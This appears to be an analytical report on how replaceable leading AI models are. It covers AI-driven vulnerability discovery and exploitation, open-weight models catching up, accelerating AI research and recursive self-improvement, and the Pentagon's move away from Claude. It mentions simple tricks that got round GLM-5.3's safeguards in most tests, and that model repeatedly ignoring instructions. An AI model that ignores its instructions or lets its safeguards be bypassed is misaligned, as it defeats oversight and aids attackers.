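No good benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code, so the evidence on this ability is indirect. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations disclosed each month. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

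But organizations were also spending far more on the search. With $100 million in free usage, they might have found many of the same flaws using an older model. AISLE, a security startup, says that even some small open-weight models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognizing a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program when nobody knows it is there, so this doesn't show that a small model could have found these flaws on its own. Still, weaker models are well suited to discovery because defenders can run many cheap searches in parallel.

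The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems to a "more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that those tools had already found what Mythos Preview would have found. There may also have been little left for any model to find, since curl is among the most heavily audited software in the world.

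The best reply is that Mythos Preview saved people's time. It raised four false alarms for every real flaw in curl, which is a poor ratio, but curl's maintainers stressed how few false alarms there were in total, and the internet company Cloudflare noticed the same. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill with exploits, which lets it try to exploit a suspected flaw before reporting it. If an engineer needs two hours to check each report, finding a real flaw takes an average of four hours when half the reports are real and 40 hours when one in twenty is.

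A weaker model needs a way to check its results to make up for its lower success rate, and a working exploit is close to the ideal check. Mythos Preview could build its own exploits, while a weaker model had to rely on human experts. An organization that lost Mythos Preview in April could have continued much of its search for flaws with other models if it had enough engineers to sort through the results. But it would have had no comparable replacement for determining which flaws an attacker could use.

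### When other closed models caught up

The length of the lead depends on what counts as catching up:

| Event | First model | Time after April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's model equals the early version of Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | about two weeks |
| Another company's model equals the stronger version | probably GPT-5.6 Sol | about 11 weeks |
| An open-weight model can build complete exploits | GLM-5.3 | under five months |
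| An open-weight model equals Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index | none by October 23 | more than six months |

For closed models, the second row is the fairest measure because it uses a version as strong as the one Anthropic's partners had. The evidence comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published in July. By then, four publicly released closed models had finished the 32-step network. The best two had done so in six and seven of ten attempts, compared with six for Mythos Preview. The strongest American models also reached the highest level of ExploitBench on about 20 of the 41 flaws, compared with 21 for Mythos Preview.

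The most likely pair is Anthropic's own Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) names them as the two models ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in August. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If GPT-5.6 Sol was not one of the pair, the next firm date is early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 171 on the cyber index, six points above Mythos Preview. The lead over closed competitors therefore lasted about 11 weeks, or at most five months.

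Both figures are shorter than the April forecasts. Graham's earliest estimate was six months, and Goldstein cited reports in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that OpenAI was about six months behind. Axios reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finalizing a similar model, so part of Anthropic's lead may have come from announcing first.

Anthropic kept improving its models. Mythos 5, which it released to vetted organizations on June 9, completed 36.7 percent of the runs on another test of long attacks, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview. So even if GPT-5.6 Sol had caught up with Mythos Preview, it may still have been behind Mythos 5. By October the two companies were level, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both at 171.

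If Anthropic had withdrawn only Mythos Preview on June 9, its partners could have switched to Mythos 5 the same day, though the government suspended that model three days later. If Anthropic's training methods had been in doubt, the partners would have had to wait for a model from OpenAI.

### How far open-weight models trailed

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI tested them on 70 of its narrow tasks, which range from ones suited to someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security to ones that require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. On the 32-step network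 it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has few such networks and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than weak hacking skill. The cause hardly matters to someone who needs a replacement, because the job is unfinished either way.

CAISI separately reached the same conclusion, that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities. This does little to show how long open-weight models would take to match Mythos Preview, which came after Opus 4.6 and was much better at exploits. On CAISI's run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2 percent.

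Kimi K3, from Moonshot, got somewhat closer in July. It completed an average of 17 steps of the network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the network once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it did not reach the highest level on any of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier in general capability, so a buyer who looked only at that would have badly overestimated it as a replacement for cyber operations.

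The big step came in August with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained specifically to find flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. The company thought the model dangerous enough to hold back its weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Z.ai then released the weights under a license that lets anyone use and modify the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

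Z.ai's figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on the CyberGym benchmark, by 84.5 to 83.8 percent. Epoch AI considers CyberGym practically exhausted as a way of telling top models apart. CyberGym is also a weak test of discovery because it gives the model a description of each flaw. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent to Mythos 5's 78.0. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra four hours helped Mythos 5 more, so giving the weaker model more time would not have closed the gap.

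GLM-5.3 appears much closer to the older Mythos Preview. It scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, about three points below CAISI's score for Mythos Preview, though the two tests may have used different settings. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, treats it as the arrival of the models the company had warned about. In May, Anthropic expected models like Mythos Preview to become widely available in six to 12 months. If GLM-5.3 counts as such a model, it arrived less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced in April.

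On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* calculates a backward-looking lag from the release dates of those two closed models. Looking forward from April 7, six and a half months had passed and no open-weight model had yet matched Mythos Preview's score.

The disagreement is mostly about how capable a model needs to be. An attacker who needs one complete exploit doesn't need the model with the best average score, and GLM-5.3 was already good enough for that purpose. A security team that wants the highest success rate across hundreds of flaws would still have noticed that GLM-5.3 was behind. It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking, because AISI's figure of four to seven months and Epoch AI's figure of six to seven come from different tests.

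### What a few months are worth

For most commercial work, using a slightly worse model for 11 weeks is an inconvenience. In cybersecurity it can matter much more, because attackers and defenders compete directly and some of the defenders' gains are permanent, since a flaw they fix in that time stays fixed after attackers get better models. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

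About 143 days passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If Anthropic had switched Mythos Preview off for a month that spring, its partners would have lost about a fifth of their head start. The evidence on discovery suggests they may have been able to find a large share of the flaws with GPT-5.5 instead, which would have limited the harm. A shutdown in October would have harmed them far less because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were better than Mythos Preview.

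The head start helps only if people use it to repair flaws, which takes longer than finding them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, about 99 percent of the previously unknown flaws it had found were still unrepaired, according to Goldstein. Power plants and water systems often run software that nobody has updated in years, partly because an update can break something else. Eleven weeks may be too short to help them much, and even the best model would mostly find more flaws that they cannot yet repair.

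Attackers can exploit a flaw even after it has been fixed, because open-source developers often publish a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this on Firefox in a controlled experiment. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working exploits for six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues note that Firefox has more than 200 million users. Giving defenders a better model does not shorten the gap between the fix and the update unless the update also reaches users sooner.

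Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, doubts that the head start mattered so much. In the autumn of 2026, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. When Lambert wrote, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and little had visibly changed. Lambert thought that a release would have increased attacks, but that risk would have grown faster rather than jumped suddenly.

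A run of critical flaws, which people called "Black October", followed in late October and included one in the programming language PHP. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by the argument but admits being nervous about it. Lambert points out that an attack needs several things to go right at once. For the Firefox exploit to work, for example, the victim has to visit a website the attacker controls.

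Lambert is probably right that some warnings in April were exaggerated. But the comparison with GLM-5.3 has a weakness, because by the time its weights came out, defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview and other models to repair software flaws. If an equally capable model had been free to download in April, attackers could have used it before any of those repairs were made. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release may therefore be evidence that the head start helped defenders.

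### What defenders used instead

Goldstein pointed out at the time that Project Glasswing reached only a tiny part of the world's vulnerable infrastructure. Everyone else had to use other models. OpenAI had its own program for vetted security teams, Trusted Access for Cyber, and GPT-5.5 was generally available from April. Opus 4.6 was also available and had a record of finding unknown flaws.

Some of the trade press presented GLM-5.2, available from June, as a full replacement for Mythos Preview. Sivesind's headline was that it "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". The main independent evidence in the article is a test by the security company Semgrep for one common kind of flaw in web applications. GLM-5.2 scored about 39 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 32 to 37 percent. This shows that a free model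 can be good at finding a specific kind of flaw, but it does not compare GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview. CAISI's results show how far behind Mythos Preview GLM-5.2 was at building exploits.

GLM-5.2 also cost less than Opus 4.6. AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models always solved. On the tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro shared with Opus 4.5, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A defender who can divide a search into many small tasks could therefore run DeepSeek about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

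Even those who had access to the best model could lose it. The US government's June 12 order cut off Mythos 5 along with Fable 5. About two weeks later, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for roughly 100 vetted American organizations, half as many as had been in Project Glasswing. Sivesind notes that some companies had built procedures around Mythos and lost access without warning. Nobody could have cut off their access to GLM-5.2 in the same way.

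Fable 5 was no simple replacement for Mythos 5 either. It is the same model, but its safeguards pass risky security questions to a weaker one. Because a security researcher's honest request can look much like an attacker's, Fable 5 may be least useful for the work that made Mythos valuable. By contrast, simple tricks got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in tests by Fasano and colleagues, so both defenders and attackers can use almost everything it can do.

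GLM-5.3 has limits as a fallback for longer operations. In tests by the security research firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, a serious drawback in a replacement for a model that people have switched off because they no longer trust it.

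## AI research: whether a lead can feed on itself

Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity helped its partners repair software, but repairing a browser doesn't improve the next Claude. A lead in AI research can improve the next model, because a developer can use its best model to build a better one, then use that one to build the model after it. People in the field call this loop *recursive self-improvement*. If each turn of the loop widens the lead, the best model could end up without a substitute even on tasks where competitors are close today.

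AI researchers think of a change to the training method, write code to test it, run an experiment on a small model and study the results. If the change looks promising, they build it into the training of the next large model. AI agents now help with most of these steps, but an experiment still runs only as fast as the chips allow.

### Working one model ahead

Developers use their models before anyone else can. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the company was running training experiments on Astra-class models by July 20. Customers got access more than six weeks later, with the rollout that Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described in early September.

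Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote on September 5 that Astra had probably been the company's "biggest competitive advantage" while others couldn't use it (post reproduced in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). He said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI moved some plans forward by six months and would ship them at its September conference instead of in mid-2027.

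This claim about product plans comes from someone with a product to sell, and the dates don't quite fit, since mid-2027 is about nine months after the conference. The company may also have given these plans priority over others. Even so, the claim suggests that a short period of sole access can be worth much more than its length would imply.

On September 8, days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced a mathematical result from a next-generation model that it described as significantly more capable. By November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that draws on more than two dozen sources. The sources gave no scores and compared each company's unreleased models with its own public ones, so the report doesn't show which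 company is ahead. Some results are public, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an Anthropic mathematician using an unreleased version of Claude.

A developer's staff have fewer substitutes than its customers do, because competitors don't sell their unreleased models. An OpenAI researcher who loses access to an unreleased model has to fall back on an older OpenAI model or on whatever competitors sell to the public.

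### What the usage figures count

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, or roughly one agent running around the clock per researcher. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher now used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

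These figures measure how much agents run, not what they achieve. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the count. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as such figures.

Two of OpenAI's other measures are closer to research output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company had far more computing power than in 2025, which would have raised the number anyway. Agents also succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them. But a human had stepped in at least once in more than half of the completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

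Evidence from outside OpenAI is similar. Epoch AI found that the share of working days on which contributors to the Codex software added very-high-effort code rose from about 2 percent to about 8 percent in a year. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich 2026) says that in August Claude led 26 percent of the model research that Anthropic tracks, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still set the tasks and supervised the work, and Benaich adds that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement. Stewart reports that, as of October, AI could not yet automate AI research, based on Epoch AI's InnovationEval, a benchmark that tests this ability.

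### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this means for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps them with nothing else. A standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, then gives

**increase in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8**

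The 8 is the increase in code, the 1 means that other work has not increased, and the exponents are the shares of time. Kwa found that the answer barely changes if code is a somewhat better or worse replacement for other work. It depends more on whether the new code is as useful as the old. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for this, and for AI helping less with critical code, gives an increase by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it.

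Research also needs chips for experiments, so the company speeds up less than its researchers do. Kwa borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

**research speedup = (labor speedup)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45**

Without extra computing power, research moves about 1.8 times as fast when researchers are 2.8 times as productive. They would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double its speed.

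METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, which would mean a speedup of about 1.7 due to AI. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it may not hold for open-ended ones.

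Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the company had also sounded more certain in public than in private. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it estimated the factor at just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and acknowledged that the true factor might exceed two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning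 threshold for automated research.

### Falling pretraining loss at OpenAI

The most striking figure comes from *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), gives the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

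overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI calculates the loss in the usual way, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent, GPT-4 gave it 40 percent and the mathematical model 47 percent. At the old rate, the improvement from GPT-4 to the mathematical model would take almost seven years. At the new rate it would take less than one.

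However, the sevenfold speedup applies only to pretraining loss, not to AI as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, even though the ECI rose by more than 20 points over much of that period. The sevenfold figure therefore compares 2026 with years in which pretraining barely improved.

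The measurement may also be flawed. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for the change. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is but does not rule it out.

Even if the acceleration is real, the data don't show whether it came from more chips, better training text, ideas from AI or some other cause. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce a rapid series of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, like the recent one in mathematics. His view suggests that most of AI's contribution is still to come.

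### The case for compounding

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) mainly argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, the company's researchers must have become far more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

Capability grows because developers use more computing power for training and use it more efficiently. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast as before for total progress to double. Cotra allows for two to three times.

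Finding a more efficient method takes labor and experiments. If they matter equally, the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in research, so making research two to three times faster requires making labor four to nine times faster. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough guess is that labor would have to be ten times faster today. Anthropic's staff informally put their actual speedup at about twelve times, but such reports can be badly wrong. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

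Kwa's figure of 3.5 for doubling the speed of research looks much lower, mainly because it leaves out Cotra's step about computing power. Under Kwa's formula, tripling the speed requires researchers to get about seven times as much done. Both methods therefore imply much more help from AI than the 2.5 Kwa estimated for the spring. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within a few months, or part of the acceleration has another cause.

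Cotra also doubts that hiring more people, however many, could have given Anthropic such a speedup. More people would have to coordinate, while AI makes each existing researcher faster. If that is right, human experts are no substitute for the best model in this kind of work.

A better model should speed up researchers further, helping them build a still better one. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that observation.

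But fast progress lengthens a lead only if the developer in front benefits more than its competitors. One reason to expect this, according to Liberty, is that competitors can buy a model only after its developer has moved on to the next. Meta, for example, reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude but gets the public version.

The leader's models may also help it get more from its chips. OpenAI says its models helped design a chip called Jalapeño. On selected tasks, code that AI wrote for the chip ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Revenue is another feedback loop, because it pays for more computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

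### Slow experiments and limited chips

Suppose a researcher spends two weeks writing code for an experiment and then waits two weeks for the result. An agent that writes the code instantly cuts the cycle from four weeks to two, and a better agent can't cut it further. The researcher could run several experiments at once, but only with more chips. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and computing power to matter more as other obstacles disappear.

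*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links. More capable models provide more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Progress keeps accelerating only if the whole loop is strong enough, so one weak link can stop the acceleration.

After METR's assessment, Davidson considers the first link much stronger than before and the third slightly stronger. The second link depends on chips. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled although its computing power was growing no faster than before, which rules out the strictest bottleneck theories. Kwa's analysis of a researcher's workday supports the same conclusion. If coding were useless without a matching amount of other work, code output could at most have doubled, but it rose eightfold. A shortage of chips could still limit progress later, and Davidson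 concludes that it "could go either way".

Some improvements also show up only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large runs four times as efficient. Researchers who can run only small experiments would see little value in it. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for runaway progress, but only a little, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and little of the gain they measure in that time can come from larger runs.

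These limits slow the leader, but they don't necessarily help anyone catch up. Chinese developers have far fewer chips than Anthropic or OpenAI, so they may be unable to use a method that works only at large scale. A chip shortage narrows a lead only when the follower has about as many chips as the leader, or needs fewer because it can copy the result.

Followers have stayed close so far by copying the leader, hiring its staff and training on its models' answers. Followers can also use the leader's public models in their own research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at the skills this research needs. Secrecy makes it harder for followers to keep up. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that could "accelerate other AI developers". But Pachocki published OpenAI's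 loss figures even though they help competitors, because shared safety measures seemed more urgent.

### A toy model of a lead

A toy model with invented numbers can show what the disagreement depends on. Measure capability in *old-pace months*, the progress that the leader made in a month before AI sped up research. Each calendar month, the leader advances by *a* old-pace months and the follower advances by *b* through its own research. The follower also closes a share *c* of the gap by copying. Then

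**next month's gap = this month's gap + (a − b) − c × this month's gap**

The gap stops changing when copying exactly cancels the difference in speed:

**gap = (a − b) / c**

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.25, the gap settles at 4 old-pace months. If the leader and follower start level, the gap reaches 2.3 after three months and 3.3 after six. With *a* = 5, *b* = 2 and *c* unchanged, it settles at 12. The leader stays faster in both cases, but the gap doesn't grow without limit because a larger gap leaves the follower more to copy.

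Nobody knows the real value of *c*, but the record gives some idea. Open-weight models were about four months behind on the ECI in early 2026. Assuming the leader was still moving at the old pace, *c* would be 0.25 only if the followers' own research had contributed nothing. If that research had contributed half as much as the leader's, *c* would be 0.125, and the two gaps would settle at 8 and 24 old-pace months.

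The gap grows without limit only if the difference in speed keeps growing or *c* falls toward zero. The compounding argument implies that the difference does keep growing, because a developer further ahead has a better model to do research with. Suppose each old-pace month of lead adds an amount *k* to the difference in speed, and nothing else makes the leader faster. The gap then grows if *k* is larger than *c* and shrinks if it is smaller. With *k* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.25, it grows by 5 percent a month and doubles in about 14 months. With *k* = 0.2 and the same *c*, it shrinks by 5 percent a month. Liberty asks essentially the same question, whether a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses", and public data are not yet enough to answer it.

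It also matters whether Anthropic has made a single jump or changed its pace. dprkay (2026) argues in a LessWrong comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, that METR's data fit a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. In the toy model, with *c* at 0.25, a 4-month lead from a single jump, measured at the old pace, shrinks to 0.7 months within half a year, while a lasting difference in pace keeps the gap open. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was only a jump, though Mowshowitz notes that one could argue this from public models alone.

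### How a constant lag hides a growing gap

Once the gap stops changing, both developers advance at the leader's pace, so the follower's lag in calendar time is the gap divided by *a*. The table uses *c* = 0.25 throughout and converts the gap to ECI points at the earlier trend of 15 points a year.

| Leader's pace (*a*) | Follower's own pace (*b*) | Gap in old-pace months | Gap in ECI points | Lag in calendar months | Months to catch up without copying |
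|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 1 |

The lag barely changes between the first row and the third, rising from 2 months to 2.4, but the gap becomes six times as large. If five ECI points still correspond to a doubling of task length, the leader can handle tasks twice as long as the follower can in the second row and eight times as long in the third.

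So the statement that "open-weight models are four months behind" becomes less reassuring as progress speeds up. Customers who lost access to the leader's model would lose much more capability in the third row than in the first. They might also wait longer for an equivalent model than the lag suggests. If the leader withdrew its model and the follower could no longer copy anything from it, the follower would have to make as much progress as 12 months brought at the old pace. At twice that pace, this would take six months.

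How much the developer itself loses depends on how well its researchers can work with the previous model. Suppose the company advances at 2 times the old pace with its best model and 1.5 times with the previous one. Two months on the previous model would set it back by one month of progress at the old pace, or two weeks at the faster pace. Stopping research for two months would set it back the full two months. The previous model looks like a fairly good substitute in this toy example, but only because the assumed difference in pace is modest and does not compound.

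OpenAI had a limited test of this in August, when it restricted Astra to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Researchers increased computing power for other models by 17 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the reduction, but nobody knows whether the replacement experiments were as valuable. The drop was also in experiments that studied Astra, not research that used it as an assistant, and an assistant might be harder to replace.

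### Whether other developers have sped up too

The two leading developers seem to have accelerated together. Anthropic's progress has been about twice as fast since October 2025, and OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026. These measures aren't comparable, so we can't use them to tell which company sped up more. The two companies' best public models were level on the ECI in late November 2026. If either company had spent the year compounding a lead over the other, a gap should have opened by then, unless the leader was keeping much more of its progress out of its public models.

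AI companies have sped up together before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models. The fourth measure, from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers were also using more trial-and-error training at the time and giving models more computing power for each answer. Other developers could copy these methods within months. They can't copy an unreleased research assistant in the same way, although they can build their own or buy a public one.

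It is less clear whether Google has kept up. In October, Benaich described the frontier as a three-lab race, but Google went from three points behind on the ECI to eight when Claude Fable 5.2 came out. A few weeks of scores are not enough to tell whether Google is improving more slowly or the timing of the release was just unlucky.

The gap between the leader and open-weight developers offers a rough test of the toy model. If the leader's pace had doubled from 1 to 2 while the open-weight developers' pace stayed at 0.5, the gap would eventually have tripled, with more than half of the increase in the first three months. The measured gap rose only from about seven ECI points in October 2025 to about eight in early 2026. Either open-weight developers accelerated too, or most of the leaders' acceleration was in models the index leaves out.

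Followers may find it harder to keep up if the leaders stop releasing their best models, because they could not use those models for research or train on their answers. According to Mills, staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop. In the toy model, if withholding the models halved both *b* and *c* while the leader kept its pace of 2, the gap would grow from 4 old-pace months to 12, and public indexes would not show the increase.

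## What happened when the US military tried to replace Claude

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense gave its staff six months to stop using Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use the model. The switch took about seven months. Benchmark scores can show that a substitute exists, but not how hard it is for a large organization to switch to it. This case is the best evidence so far of what replacing a leading model involves, though almost everyone who described it had a stake in the dispute.

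The military depended on Claude more than most customers do. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the lawsuit that followed. In February 2026, during the dispute, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* reported that Claude was still the only AI model available on the military's classified systems. The Pentagon used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI only for unclassified work. The military had already used Claude during its January raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

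### What the two sides wanted

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet control such weapons reliably. He also argued that surveillance with AI can use information about Americans in ways lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws.

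The Pentagon held that the military should decide how to use a lawful tool. It said in a statement that it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the model is running on the military's systems, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

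On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the department had many other vendors. He then threatened to declare Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, a label that would bar its products from military systems, and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implies that the military could manage without Claude and the second implies that it could not, so neither is good evidence of how replaceable the model was.

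Anthropic refused the terms. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, allowing up to six months for those that relied on them. Hegseth formally made the designation on March 3. A memo dated March 5 gave the Pentagon's components 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Claude.

### What staff and contractors expected

Many Claude users did not want to lose it. In a Reuters report that Air Force Times carried in March, an IT contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated procedures with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

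At first, some staff replaced Claude with manual work, which was much worse than using any AI model. One official said they had gone back to searching large datasets by hand, using tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the agents they had built to sift through data. Another senior official acknowledged the frustration but said developers should not have relied on a single tool.

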